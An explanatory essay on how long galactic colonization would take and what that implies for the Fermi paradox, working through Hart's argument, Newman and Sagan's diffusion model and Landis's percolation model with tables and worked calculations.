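# How long it takes to colonize a galaxy: diffusion, percolation and settlement-front models of the Fermi paradox

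## Why the speed of settlement matters to the question of where the aliens are

Many astronomers think that other technological civilizations have probably arisen in the Milky Way, yet there is no sign that any of them has come here. This apparent conflict is the Fermi paradox. If a civilization that began settling other stars would fill the galaxy in a few million years, the absence of aliens on Earth is good evidence that none ever began. But if it would need longer than the galaxy has existed, we can infer very little from their absence. Three mathematical models have shaped the dispute over how long settlement would take: William Newman and Carl Sagan's diffusion model (1981), Geoffrey Landis's percolation model (1998), and the simulations of settlement among moving stars in *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* (2020), by Carroll-Nellenback, Frank and colleagues.

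The argument depends on only a few facts about the galaxy, mainly its size, number of stars and age. Most of its stars lie in a flat disk about 100,000 light-years across, with the Sun roughly halfway between the center and the rim, according to ESA's *Anatomy of the Milky Way* (2018). ESA counts a few hundred billion stars, and Prantzos (2013) uses 100 billion in *A joint analysis of the Drake equation and the Fermi paradox*, so the number is on the order of 10^11. Prantzos puts the galaxy's age at about 10 billion years and ESA at roughly 13 billion, a difference that matters little here because the dispute is over factors of a thousand.

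### From Fermi's question to Hart's argument

In the summer of 1950, over lunch at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory in New Mexico, the physicist Enrico Fermi asked where everybody was. *Where Is Everybody?*, a 1985 Los Alamos report by Jones, collects letters from the three colleagues at the table, Emil Konopinski, Edward Teller and Herbert York. The group had talked about flying saucers on the walk over but had moved on to another subject by the time Fermi asked his question. The others laughed because they all understood that he meant extraterrestrials. York recalled that Fermi went through the chances of Earth-like planets, life, intelligence and lasting technology, and concluded that visitors ought to have reached Earth long ago and many times over. York warned that his memory of Fermi's explanation for their absence was hazy, but he recalled Fermi thinking that interstellar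 flight might be impossible or never worth the effort, or that civilizations might not last long enough to manage it.

Fermi never published anything on the subject. Gray (2016), in *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox*, reads his remark as doubting interstellar travel, not the existence of aliens. The name came later. Scientific American's *The Fermi Paradox Is Not Fermi's, and It Is Not a Paradox* traces it to a 1977 paper by the physicist David Stephenson and proposes "Hart-Tipler argument" as a more accurate label. Milan Ćirković replied to Gray in *Fermi's Paradox Is a Daunting Problem* (2016) that the history of a name has no bearing on whether the idea is sound. He is right, but the history is still useful because it leads to the text that set out the reasoning.

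The astrophysicist Michael Hart's short paper *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth* (1975) begins with the observation, which he called Fact A, that there are no intelligent beings from outer space on Earth now. This allows for past visitors, provided that none stayed.

1. Ships that can reach other stars are possible, and other civilizations, if there were any, would eventually build them.
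2. Such a civilization would settle the galaxy, and would need only a small part of the galaxy's age to cross it.
3. No settlers are here (Fact A).
4. Therefore no other such civilization exists in the galaxy.

Hart knew that Fact A might have other explanations, and he spent most of the paper on them. He answered the claim that interstellar flight is too hard by calculating the fuel needed for a fusion-powered ship to accelerate to a tenth of the speed of light and stop at its destination. If a third of the fusion energy goes into motion, the ship must set out with about nine times its own weight in fuel, which Hart considered modest. The voyage to Sirius, one of the nearest stars, would take 88 years. That is a long time for a human crew, but not for travelers in suspended animation, a species with a longer lifespan, or a ship on which one generation succeeds another.

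Aliens may be able to reach Earth but not want to, perhaps because they prefer contemplation or keep Earth as a nature reserve. Hart answered that any such motive would have to hold for every civilization in the galaxy throughout its history, since a single change of mind would be enough to send settlers out. The astronomer Jason Wright, in Nautilus' *Galactic Settlement and the Fermi Paradox* (2020), calls the assumption that one motive could hold so widely the "monocultural fallacy". Hart made the same objection to the idea that aliens came long ago and left, which leaves unexplained why no later arrivals stayed, though Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues point out that the traces of an old visit may have vanished.

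The remaining possibility was that the aliens are still on their way. Prantzos traced this explanation to a 1686 book by the French writer Bernard de Fontenelle, long before Hart. In it, a marchioness objects that people from the Moon would have visited us by now, and Fontenelle can only suggest that they are still practicing. That was a reasonable reply for readers who thought the universe was 6,000 years old. To show that it fails in a galaxy 10 billion years old, Hart estimated how long settlement would take. He imagined expeditions to the 100 nearest stars, all within 20 light-years, after which each new settlement would send out its own expeditions. If ships traveled at a tenth of light speed with no pause between trips, the settlement front, the moving boundary between settled and unsettled space, would cross most of the galaxy in 650,000 years. If each pause lasted about as long as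 a voyage, the time would roughly double.

Hart took two million years as a round figure and divided the age of the galaxy into 5,000 periods of that length. If aliens simply haven't had time to reach us, then the first space-faring species took some 5,000 periods to appear, and ours followed less than one period later. Hart thought this coincidence too remarkable to believe.

Frank Tipler, a mathematical physicist, made the same case in 1980 with machines in place of settlers. He proposed sending self-replicating probes, an idea that goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann. Each probe would use local material to build copies of itself and send them on to further stars. Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026) quotes Tipler's argument that the home civilization need only pay for enough probes to be sure that one succeeds in copying itself, after which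 the rest of the galaxy can be reached at no further expense. Tipler assumed only the rockets of his day, yet Universe Today's *Before we Develop Self-Replicating Machines to Explore the Universe* quotes him as saying the process would take "less than 300 million years", about 3 percent of the galaxy's age. Probes also avoid some of the obstacles that living settlers face, such as the need for a pleasant planet, which is why Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, warns against treating the two kinds of expansion as one.

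### Freitas's objection

Robert Freitas, who had designed a self-replicating probe, denied that any of this amounts to a paradox. In *There Is No Fermi Paradox* (1985), he wrote the inference out in steps: if aliens exist, they are probably here; if they are here, we have probably observed them; we have not observed them; therefore they do not exist. The conclusion would follow without the word "probably", but it does not follow with it, because a probable thing can fail to happen. Freitas also rejected restating the argument in terms of probabilities, because there are no statistics about aliens from which to take them. He estimated that surveys had left 99.96 percent of the surface area in the Solar System unexamined for objects 1 to 10 meters in size, so nobody could assert that no probe is here.

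The logical point is correct but weakens Hart's argument only slightly, because he wrote that Fact A provides "strong evidence", not proof. The objection about searching is a bigger problem for Tipler than for Hart. Hart's settlers would be living on Earth, where we would notice them, but we could easily miss a silent probe a few meters long in the asteroid belt. That remains true even though spacecraft have mapped the Moon and planets far better since 1985.

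The part of the objection that survives is the demand to quantify how strongly anyone should have expected visitors. *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox* (2026) does this by varying eight parameters and counting as a solution every combination that puts the probability of contact at 5 percent or less. For Hart's argument, the most important number is the time a civilization needs to cross the galaxy, which appears in his second premise.

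### Ship speed and front speed

Hart's 650,000 years rests on a front that moves as fast as the ships do, and Newman and Sagan accused him of confusing the two speeds. Ship speed is the speed of a single vessel between two stars. Front speed is the average speed at which the settlement front advances, and it includes all the years in which no ship is in flight because the newest settlement is still building up the population and industry to launch one. For hops of equal length,

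front speed = hop length / (travel time + pause before the next launch).

Suppose each hop is 10 light-years long and ships travel at a tenth of light speed, so each voyage lasts 100 years. A disk 100,000 light-years wide is 10,000 hops across. The crossing time, or the time the front needs to get from one side of the galaxy to the other, is therefore 10,000 × (100 years + pause).

| Pause at each stop | Time per hop | Front speed (fraction of light speed) | Crossing time |
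|---|---|---|---|
| none | 100 years | 0.1 | 1 million years |
| 100 years | 200 years | 0.05 | 2 million years |
| 1,000 years | 1,100 years | 0.009 | 11 million years |
| 10,000 years | 10,100 years | 0.001 | about 100 million years |
| 100,000 years | 100,100 years | 0.0001 | about 1 billion years |
| 1,000,000 years | 1,000,100 years | 0.00001 | about 10 billion years |

Once the pause is much longer than the voyage, faster ships hardly shorten the crossing. With a pause of 1,000 years, ships traveling at the speed of light would cut the crossing time only from 11 million years to 10.1 million. Slower ships delay the front little if they make long hops. *Galactic exploration by directed self-replicating probes* (Barlow 2012) applies the same formula to probes that move at a hundredth of light speed, make hops of 100 light-years and spend 1,000 years building a factory at each stop. Each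 voyage lasts 10,000 years, so the pause adds only a tenth to the time per hop, and the front moves at ten-elevenths of the ship speed. Barlow's total is around 10 million years. Although these probes are ten times slower than the ships in the table, their front advances exactly as fast as the one with the 1,000-year pause.

Slow travel alone does not explain why aliens, if they exist, have not reached us either. Centauri Dreams reports a calculation by Wright that probes moving from star to star at about the speed of Voyager would reach every star in the galaxy within 2 billion years. At that speed a 10-light-year hop takes about 200,000 years, so a 10,000-year pause before the next hop would add only about 5 percent to the time.

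For the crossing time to reach the age of the galaxy, the pause has to approach a million years, and it has to be that long nearly everywhere. A front can go around a settlement that waits a million years if the neighbors wait only a thousand, so the faster settlements determine its speed. Hart's reply to the contemplative aliens applies here too. Anyone who wants to explain Fact A by long pauses needs a reason why almost every settlement would be slow.

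Shorter delays still weaken the argument. Suppose one other civilization began to spread at a random moment in the past 10 billion years. The chance that it started too recently to have reached Earth is at most about the crossing time divided by 10 billion years. That is 1 in 5,000 for Hart's two million years, 1 in 100 for 100 million years, and 1 in 10 for a billion. The chance is somewhat higher if civilizations could not have arisen early on. Kipping's most cautious estimate, which allows time for rocky planets to form and then for evolution to take as long as it did on Earth, puts the first civilizations no earlier than 6.5 billion years ago. For a billion-year crossing, the chance then rises to roughly 1 in 6 or 7.

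If crossing the galaxy takes a billion years, it is fairly plausible that one civilization exists and has not reached us yet, but much less plausible that many do and none has. If ten civilizations had started independently over the full 10 billion years, the chance that all ten started too late would be about 1 in 10 billion. If the settlement front eventually reaches everywhere, Fact A is unsurprising for any number of civilizations only when the crossing time is close to the age of the galaxy.

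The hop-and-pause formula assumes that last condition and much else. The length of the pause is chosen by hand, though it should be derived from an account of how settlements grow and why they launch ships. The formula also assumes that every settlement sends out a successor, so no chain of settlements ever dies out. And because it follows a single line of hops across the disk, it gives the crossing time but not the fill-in time, the time until every system that can be settled has been settled, which may be far longer if the front passes some systems by. Each of the three models drops at least one of these assumptions. For each model, the questions are how fast the front moves, whether it can stop, and whether it leaves places empty, and if so, for how long.

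## Newman and Sagan: settlement as slow diffusion

William Newman and Carl Sagan tried to derive the pause between hops from how populations grow and spread. In their model, the settlement front moved so slowly that even the nearest civilization might not have reached Earth yet. They described the model in a Cornell University report, *Galactic Civilizations* (1978), and published it in the journal *Icarus* in 1981.

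They expected long pauses based on the history of settlement on Earth. The Phoenicians settled Carthage, the Carthaginians settled ports in Iberia, the Iberians reached America, and the United States now explores the Solar System, but each settlement took centuries or millennia to become able to send out its own expeditions. Universe Today's *Beyond “Fermi’s Paradox” II* repeats their comparison with Rome, which a person can cross on foot in a day but took far longer to build.

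### A random walk with growth

Newman and Sagan borrowed their mathematics from ecology, where it had worked well for the spread of muskrats through central Europe after 1905. The simplest case is a drunkard on a street of evenly spaced lampposts, who staggers from one post to the next and is as likely to go left as right. Because most of the steps cancel out, after 100 steps he is typically only about 10 posts from where he began. The diffusion coefficient D measures how quickly a crowd of such walkers spreads. If each step has length ℓ and takes a time τ, then along a line

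D = ℓ² / 2τ.

The typical distance traveled grows with the square root of time, so going twice as far takes four times as long. Random movement alone cannot produce a front that advances steadily.

Growth changes this. Newman and Sagan used logistic growth, in which a small population grows at a constant rate γ per year, and growth then slows to zero as the population nears the carrying capacity K, the most that its surroundings can support. If n is the population density at position x and time t, growth and wandering together give

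∂n/∂t = γn(1 − n/K) + D ∂²n/∂x².

The first term on the right is births minus deaths, and the second is arrivals minus departures. In 1937, Ronald Fisher studied this equation to describe how an advantageous gene spreads, and Andrey Kolmogorov and two colleagues studied it independently. They found that it has wave solutions that keep their shape and move at a constant speed.

The speed depends on the thinly populated region ahead of the wave, where crowding does not yet matter and n/K is close to zero. Suppose the density there falls off as e^(−s(x − vt)), where v is the speed of the wave and s measures how abruptly the population thins out. Substituting this into the equation gives

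v = γ/s + Ds.

The smallest possible v is 2√(Dγ), which occurs at s = √(γ/D). Kolmogorov and his colleagues proved that a population that starts with a sharp edge spreads at a speed that approaches this minimum.

In Fisher's equation, people leave a nearly empty world as readily as a full one, so a vanishingly small population extends infinitely far ahead of the wave. To model interstellar settlers, Newman and Sagan instead made the diffusion coefficient rise with population density. This gives the front a sharp edge with nobody beyond it and slows it down. With D now standing for the coefficient's value on a full world, the speed falls from 2√(Dγ) to about 0.7√(Dγ) if the coefficient is proportional to the density, and to about 0.45√(Dγ) if it is proportional to the square of the density.

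In this model only frontier worlds send out settlers, because the net flow of people depends on differences in population density, and worlds deep inside settled space are all equally full. Newman and Sagan also argued that a full world needs nearly all its resources to maintain its own population, and that its ships would have to cross the whole settled region to find an empty planet. Settlements at the edge have more resources to spare and are closer to empty planets.

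### The speed of the front

Three inputs determine the speed. For the growth rate, Newman and Sagan chose 10^-4 per year, or one additional person a year for every 10,000. The human population grew about six times as fast in the centuries before 1750 and about a hundred times as fast in the 1970s, but they thought that a civilization with interstellar ships must have learned long ago to limit its growth. For the emigration rate, the fraction of a world's population that leaves for another system each year, they chose 10^-8. For a planet with Earth's population, that is roughly one ship carrying 10,000 people every century. The third input is the square of the hop length, which they set at 10 square parsecs, so each hop is about 3.2 parsecs, or 10 light-years.

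In three dimensions, D is the emigration rate times the squared hop length, divided by 6. That gives 1.7 × 10^-8 square parsecs per year, which Newman and Sagan rounded to 2 × 10^-8. They also set the numerical factor in front of the square root to 1, since it is close to 1 in every version of the model. The front speed is then

v = √(Dγ) = √(1.7 × 10^-8 × 10^-4) ≈ 1.3 × 10^-6 parsecs per year.

This is about 1.3 kilometers per second, less than a tenth of the speed of the Voyager spacecraft. Newman and Sagan said that even faster-than-light travel would hardly speed up the front, because the pauses are so long.

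At this speed the front takes about 2.5 million years to advance by one hop and 24 billion years to cross the galaxy, roughly twice the galaxy's age. For this reason, the radio astronomer Frank Drake (1985) listed slow diffusion among the possible solutions to the Fermi paradox.

### The critical lifetime

If civilizations are common, a front does not have to cross the galaxy to reach Earth. Newman and Sagan therefore calculated the critical lifetime, which is how long the nearest civilization must last for its front to get here. Suppose that b civilizations arise in the galaxy each year and that each lasts L years, so that bL of them exist at any one time. Newman and Sagan assumed 250 billion stars, one per cubic parsec, which puts the nearest civilization at a typical distance of

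d = (2.5 × 10^11 / bL)^(1/3) parsecs.

Its front covers a distance vL in its lifetime. Setting vL equal to d and solving for L gives the critical lifetime:

L_c = (2.5 × 10^11 / b)^(1/4) × v^(−3/4).

They used 0.1 per year for b, calling it a semi-informed guess. The first factor is then about 1,260 and the second about 26,000, so the critical lifetime is 33 million years. If civilizations last that long, 3.3 million of them exist at once, and the nearest is about 42 parsecs (140 light-years) away.

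Shorter lifetimes leave most of the galaxy empty, because each civilization settles a smaller region and fewer civilizations exist at any one time. Newman and Sagan found that the chance of two civilizations' territories meeting is at most about (L/L_c)^4, where L is a civilization's lifetime and L_c is the critical lifetime. The share of space that is settled at any moment is about the same. If civilizations last 3.3 million years, a tenth of the critical lifetime, only about 1 part in 10,000 of the galaxy is settled. Every world behind a civilization's front fills to capacity, so the empty space lies between civilizations whose expansion ended before they could meet.

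Newman and Sagan also considered zero population growth. The total population then stays constant, so people spread ever more thinly and emigrate less and less. The same equation describes how heat spreads from a nuclear explosion into cold air. In the version they used, the distance the front has covered grows only as the eighth root of time, so going twice as far takes 256 times as long. The critical lifetime in this case is 1.3 × 10^10 years, about the age of the universe.

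### How much depends on the inputs

Newman and Sagan called the dependence on the inputs "entrancingly weak". The front speed v varies as the square root of each of the three inputs, and the critical lifetime varies as v^(−3/4), so the critical lifetime varies as each input to the power −3/8. Growth ten times as fast shortens the critical lifetime by a factor of only 2.4. The table shows the effect of larger changes.

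| Growth rate (per year) | Emigration rate (per year) | Squared hop length (square parsecs) | Crossing time | Critical lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-4 | 10^-8 | 10 | 24 billion years | 33 million years |
| 10^-6 | 10^-8 | 10 | 240 billion years | 185 million years |
| 10^-2 | 10^-8 | 10 | 2.4 billion years | 5.8 million years |
| 10^-4 | 3 × 10^-4 | 10 | 140 million years | 690,000 years |
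| 10^-4 | 3 × 10^-4 | 1,000 | 14 million years | 120,000 years |

The last row uses the highest emigration rate and longest hops that Newman and Sagan considered. That emigration rate is their estimate for the European settlement of North America in the 18th century, a rate they thought prohibitively expensive for starships. With these values, the critical lifetime is about 270 times shorter than in the first row, and the crossing time about 1,700 times shorter. Even with a small exponent, a result can change greatly when the inputs are uncertain by factors of thousands. The crossing time, which matters most for Hart's argument, is also more sensitive to the inputs than the critical lifetime. David Brin, in *Xenology*, thought that Newman and Sagan's assumptions were extremely conservative, and that even these made it only barely possible that the nearest expanding civilization had not reached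 us yet.

### Stars as separate places

A more basic problem with the figure of 2.5 million years per hop is that the diffusion equation treats the population as a continuous gas. This is reasonable only if the front is much wider than the distance between settlements. The width of the front is about √(D/γ), which is 0.013 parsecs for the standard inputs, while the next settlement is 3.2 parsecs away. The equation therefore models people spreading and reproducing across about 250 front-widths of empty space that a real ship would fly through.

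The calculation looks different if stars are separate places. Suppose a ship lands 10,000 people on a planet that can support 4 billion, and that the planet sends out ships of its own only when it is full. Its population must grow by a factor of 400,000, which at 10^-4 per year takes

ln(400,000) / 10^-4 ≈ 130,000 years.

A voyage at a tenth of the speed of light adds only a century. The front then moves almost 20 times as fast as in the diffusion equation and crosses the galaxy in about 1.3 billion years. The critical lifetime falls to about 3.6 million years.

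This probably explains why the published figure differs so much from the one in the report. According to Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues, the threshold in the 1981 article was about 3 million years, a tenth of the 1978 value. Treating stars as separate places gives almost the same number without changing the growth rate or the hop length.

The change also makes the crossing time much more sensitive to the growth rate. The pause is now inversely proportional to the growth rate, so a hundredfold increase in that rate shortens the crossing time almost a hundredfold, compared with only tenfold in the diffusion equation. The emigration rate hardly matters, as long as a full planet can send out a ship within a few thousand years.

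### The dispute with Eric Jones

Eric Jones of Los Alamos had already simulated settlement one system at a time. Newman and Sagan reported his conclusion that the front could hardly move slower than about 10 percent of ship speed, while Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues give 6 percent for his 1978 simulation. If ships travel at a tenth of light speed, the front would cross the galaxy in 10 to 17 million years. In a conference paper, *Estimates of expansion time scales*, Jones concluded that only extreme assumptions about population growth, emigration or the range of ships could slow or stop the expansion.

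Newman and Sagan thought the models diverged because Jones let every full world send out settlers, including worlds far behind the frontier. If settlers come only from the surface of the settled sphere, their number is proportional to the population to the power 2/3. The population then grows as the cube of time, and the radius grows at a steady rate. If settlers come from the whole sphere, the population grows exponentially and the front keeps accelerating, which Newman and Sagan considered an error.

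They may have been right about emigration from the interior, but a fast front does not require it. With growth of 1 percent a year, roughly the human rate when they wrote, a new settlement fills its planet in 1,300 years instead of 130,000. If ships travel at a tenth of light speed and leave only from the frontier, the front moves at about 7 percent of ship speed, which is within Jones's range. So the growth rate alone can explain the difference between the two models. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues likewise say that the 1981 calculation reproduced Jones's results and gave a slow front only when Newman and Sagan assumed low population growth.

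### Would every settlement grow slowly?

Newman and Sagan's main argument for low growth came from the astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner. In *Population Explosion and Interstellar Expansion*, von Hoerner (1975) imagined a civilization that grows by 2 percent a year and sends its surplus population to other stars at almost the speed of light. Its territory must also grow by 2 percent a year. By the time the territory has a radius of 150 light-years, its edge would have to move faster than light. The civilization reaches that size in only 500 years and must then limit its growth anyway. Newman and Sagan concluded that every lasting society must keep its growth rate very low.

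That argument is convincing for full planets, but γ in their equation is the growth rate on an almost empty one, since the carrying capacity already accounts for crowding. Ten thousand people on a new planet could grow by 1 percent a year for a thousand years before they ran short of room, even if their home world had not grown for a million years. Newman and Sagan partly answer this by arguing that settlers who arrive after generations on a ship would come from a society with strict birth control. But the settlers would have to keep practicing it for more than 100,000 years on a planet with room to spare.

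Von Hoerner's result also makes population pressure a doubtful motive for leaving, since emigration would not relieve crowding. Drake calculated that sending a kilogram to another star at a tenth of light speed takes about 7 million times as much energy as putting it into a space habitat near home, and around 100 million times as much if the ship also has to brake. He concluded that an intelligent civilization would not settle the stars on a large scale.

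Others concluded that settlers would go for different reasons. Jones (1985), in *Where Are They?*, expected them to be the few people who never lose their wanderlust. In *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, Wright, Mullan and colleagues (2014) pointed out that Europeans first settled the Americas and Australia in small numbers, for social and political reasons, once they had the ships. A planet whose population never grows could still send out a ship every 10,000 years. They estimated that this would fill the galaxy within a billion years, even with ships about as slow as today's probes, partly because the stars' motions carry settlements along.

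### Would every civilization stop?

The critical lifetime matters only if expansion ends. Newman and Sagan offered several reasons why it might. Many of their colleagues thought that few civilizations survive more than 10 million years, and those that do may have changed so much that settlement no longer interests them. People who had abolished aging, for example, might consider starflight too dangerous.

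Wright and colleagues call this loss of interest a case of the monocultural fallacy, and they add a physical reason to doubt that all settlements would share it. Settlements many light-years apart cannot act together, because a message takes longer to arrive than cultures take to change, so each would develop separately. Extinction does not require a shared motive, but it also becomes less likely as a species spreads, since no single disaster can reach all its worlds.

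With Newman and Sagan's birth rate of 0.1 civilizations per year and front speed of 1.3 × 10^-6 parsecs per year, about 90 civilizations arose in the past 100 million years close enough for their fronts to have reached Earth by now. All 90, and all their settlements, must have stopped expanding before reaching Earth. A faster front would raise the number. If civilizations are much rarer than Newman and Sagan assumed, fewer need to have stopped, but then Hart is closer to being right.

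Sagan and Newman defended the model in 1983 in a reply to Tipler, whose position they called the "solipsistic approach to extraterrestrial intelligence". As Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues summarize it, they argued that only well-populated planets would launch ships and that every civilization would expand for only a finite time. They also argued that nobody would build Tipler's self-replicating probes, because they would be dangerous and impossible to control.

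The claim about well-populated planets is reasonable if starships are as expensive as Drake calculated, but it explains only why the front pauses. Explaining the absence of settlers on Earth depends on the other claim, that expansion always ends. It would be easier to believe that some settlements stop while others continue, but the diffusion model applies the same rule to every frontier world.

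## Landis: settlement as percolation

Geoffrey Landis, a NASA scientist and science fiction writer, wanted an explanation that did not rest on the monocultural fallacy, so his model does not assume that settlers share a common policy. Some settlements found others and some never do, which means an expansion can stop or leave gaps. He presented the model at a 1993 symposium, with proceedings published as NASA's *Vision-21* (1993), and published it again in the *Journal of the British Interplanetary Society* as *The Fermi Paradox* (1998).

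### Settlers who stay at home

Landis assumed that starflight is possible but so difficult that ships have a maximum range. He cited the physicist Freeman Dyson's estimate that one type of starship would cost about as much as the gross national product and take 200 years to travel 4 light-years. Because of the limited range, settlers can reach only a few suitable stars directly and must reach the rest by way of new settlements. Landis also assumed that distance makes each settlement culturally independent long before it can build its own ships, so it need not follow its founders' plans.

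Each new settlement has a colonizing probability P, the chance that it becomes a colonizing society and settles every empty suitable system within range. If it doesn't, it never settles another system. The model doesn't allow a society to settle an occupied system, because Landis thought an interstellar invasion would almost certainly fail.

Landis estimated the number of neighbors by searching a star catalog for single stars similar to the Sun, and found five within 30 light-years. He could only guess at P, and chose 1/3 because humanity seemed to him equally likely to destroy itself, to survive without expanding into space, or to keep expanding until it could settle other stars.

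### The percolation threshold

These rules turn settlement into a percolation problem. Physicists use percolation theory to study, for example, whether water can seep through porous rock. The water soon reaches a dead end if few pores are open, but if enough are open, they join into channels that run all the way through. The change is abrupt, and a channel extends indefinitely only when the share of open pores exceeds a value called the percolation threshold. In Landis's model, colonizing societies correspond to the open pores.

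Landis's simulation used a cubic lattice, in which star systems sit at the corners of stacked cubes and each has six neighbors. One of a new settlement's neighbors is the system its founders came from, which leaves five to settle. If the settlement is a colonizing society, it settles all five, and on average 5P of those become colonizing societies in turn. The chain should keep growing if 5P is greater than 1, which gives a rough estimate of 1/5 for the threshold.

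The true threshold is higher, about 0.31, because the estimate counts some systems more than once. It assumes that a home world settles six neighbors and that each of those has five new systems to settle, for a total of 30 targets in the second round. Only 18 different systems lie two hops from home, because different routes can lead to the same system, as when one goes north and then east and another goes east and then north. Settlements therefore compete for the same empty worlds, and a larger share of them must be colonizing societies to keep the expansion going.

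### Three ways to leave Earth empty

If P is below the threshold, every expansion ends, and the outermost settlements are all stay-at-home societies. Suppose P is 0.1. The home world founds 6 settlements. On average, those found at most 3 more, which found at most 1.5 more, and so on, for an average total of no more than 12. At the density of Landis's catalog count, a galactic disk 1,000 light-years thick contains about 350 million suitable stars. A million such civilizations would occupy less than 4 percent of them, even if a tenth of their settlements wanted to expand. The model's best result is that it makes Fact A unsurprising without requiring that starflight be impossible or that everyone prefer to stay at home.

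Above the threshold, an expansion can continue without limit and fill most of space, but it leaves voids, which are unsettled regions surrounded by settled space. A system stays empty if all six of its neighbors are stay-at-home societies, so the share of empty systems is at least (1 − P)^6, or about 9 percent if P is 1/3 and 1.6 percent if P is 1/2. The true share is higher because some neighbors are themselves never settled. (The 1993 text prints the formula as P^N, where N is the number of neighbors, but Landis's rule implies (1 − P)^N. The printed version would make voids more common as P rises.)

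By the same arithmetic, a civilization also has about a 9 percent chance of stopping after its first six settlements if P is 1/3. An expansion can therefore stop by chance even when P is above the threshold. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (Wiley, 2011) describes a simulation at P = 1/3 in which non-colonizing settlements surrounded every colonizing one and ended the expansion.

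Close to the threshold, settled and empty regions of every size exist side by side. Landis's simulation, with P at 1/3 and the threshold at 0.311, produced a ragged settled region with large voids. He found it interesting that his guesses placed the galaxy so near the threshold. This may be a coincidence, because the model has no mechanism that moves P toward the threshold and Landis said there was no way to estimate P reliably.

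Large voids become very rare as P rises. Sealing off a block of 27 systems on the cubic lattice takes 54 settlements that send out no colonies, and at P = 1/2 any given block has a less than 1 in 10^16 chance of being sealed off this way. If P is well above the threshold and Earth is in a void, the void is probably small, with inhabited systems just outside it. Landis therefore had to explain why we don't hear from them. He suggested that they communicate by laser, whose narrow beams would rarely cross our path. For transmitters of the same power and size, light with a wavelength of 500 nanometers would arrive 100 million times more concentrated than 5-millimeter microwaves. Narrow beams could explain why we don't overhear these neighbors' conversations, but not why none of them has tried to contact us.

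### Real stars instead of a lattice

Real stars are unevenly spaced, so a ship's range can limit which stars settlers can reach. Reactor's *The Fermi Paradox, Percolation, and Inbreeding* (2026) gives the example of humans whose ships have a range of 6 light-years. They could settle Alpha Centauri and Barnard's Star, then Ross 154 from Barnard's Star, but could go no farther unless they also settled brown dwarfs, objects too small to shine as stars do. With a range of 7.7 light-years, they could reach Tau Ceti, about 12 light-years away, but only by a 60-light-year route.

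Cartin (2014), in *Quantifying the Fermi paradox in the local Solar neighborhood*, replaced the lattice with the positions of the 5,481 known star systems within 40 parsecs (130 light-years) of the Sun. He varied the range of the ships and the chance that a system within range is settled. Unlike Landis's colonizing societies, his can each settle some neighbors and skip others. He ran 1,000 trials for each range, first with all systems and then with only the 2,182 brighter single stars, which include no red dwarfs.

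| Stars included | Ship range (parsecs) | Average number of neighbors | Lowest chance of settlement at which others reach the Sun | Systems connected to the Sun if all are settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2 | 1.84 | 0.390 | 91 |
| All | 3 | 5.83 | 0.146 | 2,111 |
| All | 4 | 13.4 | 0.088 | 5,138 |
| Brighter single stars | 4 | 3.11 | 0.422 | 8 |
| Brighter single stars | 5 | 5.88 | 0.246 | 1,926 |
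| Brighter single stars | 6 | 10.4 | 0.168 | 2,158 |

The rows with nearly six neighbors correspond most closely to Landis's lattice. Among the brighter stars, the Sun lies in what Cartin calls a "galactic cul-de-sac". Ships with a range of 4.2 parsecs could settle a nearby cluster of 922 stars but could not reach the Sun, whose own cluster has only seven stars. With a range of 4.3 parsecs, the two clusters join.

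Settlers could miss us this way, but only if their ships fall short by a tenth of a parsec and they ignore dim stars. When Cartin included all systems, the sudden jump disappeared. His catalog also lacks many faint stars at larger distances. If systems were spread uniformly, doubling the radius would give eight times as many, but his counts grow only by a factor of about 4.4. Some of the gaps in the network are therefore due to stars missing from the catalog.

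Cartin (2015), in *Upper limits on the probability of an interstellar civilization arising in the local Solar neighborhood*, used the same approach to set an upper limit on how common spacefaring species could be, given that none has come here. If settlers from any of 2,111 systems would have reached us, and each system had more than about a 0.14 percent chance of producing them, the chance that none did would be below 5 percent. The limit is much weaker if ships have a short range or settlers are reluctant, because settlers could then have reached us from fewer systems.

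Even a complete map of the Sun's surroundings would not represent the whole galaxy. *The contact frontier in Galactic civilization networks* (Tsumura 2026) models signals rather than settlements, linking two civilizations if a signal can travel between them within one civilization's lifetime. In a uniform disk, a giant connected network forms once each civilization has about 4.5 others within reach. But stars thin out toward the rim, and if civilizations near the Sun have one other within reach on average, the connected network extends only to about 14,000 light-years from the center, roughly half the Sun's distance. Ships with a fixed range would also find more targets near the center, so the same P could be above the threshold there and below it farther out.

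### How long can a void stay empty?

Landis's model predicts which systems settlers will reach but not when, although his figures allow an estimate. Dyson's ship travels at 2 percent of light speed and needs 1,500 years to cover 30 light-years. With another 1,000 years before each new launch, a straight chain of settlements crosses the galaxy in about 8 million years. Even if detours made the route five times as long, as on the way to Tau Ceti, the crossing would take about 40 million years. The galaxy is billions of years old, so a void left by an early civilization has to last far longer than the expansion that created it.

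Voids survive in the model because a society that stays at home never later decides to expand. Landis defended this assumption by suggesting that a civilization that had not expanded for millions of years would probably have become stable and lost any urge to expand. Even if that is true of many societies, a void lasts only if it is true of every society on its border. For six neighbors to have an even chance of all staying at home for a billion years, each would have to change its mind less than once in almost 9 billion years on average. A larger void has more neighbors, so it is even less likely to stay empty.

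A society that stays at home because ships are expensive might send them later, when it is richer. In *A conversation with Geoffrey Landis on space colonization on 10 April 2014* (Beckstead, 2014), Landis recalls Dyson's point that starflight would become much more affordable if economic growth continued long enough.

Wiley called the model's assumptions "unnatural" and changed two of them. In one simulation, settlements died after 20 steps and left their systems open to newcomers. In another, every settlement had a small chance at each step of switching between colonizing and staying at home. Both filled the region at P = 1/3, the value at which his original version had stopped. Wiley concluded that any chance of switching is enough for settlements to eventually fill every void. Deaths have the same effect, provided settlements live long enough that the whole civilization doesn't die out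 first.

Landis's own assumptions make it hard to reject the change that allows settlements to die. One of the three futures behind his guess for P was self-destruction, but a settlement that destroys itself can no longer keep others out of its system. Only settlements that survive and don't found new colonies can form a lasting barrier.

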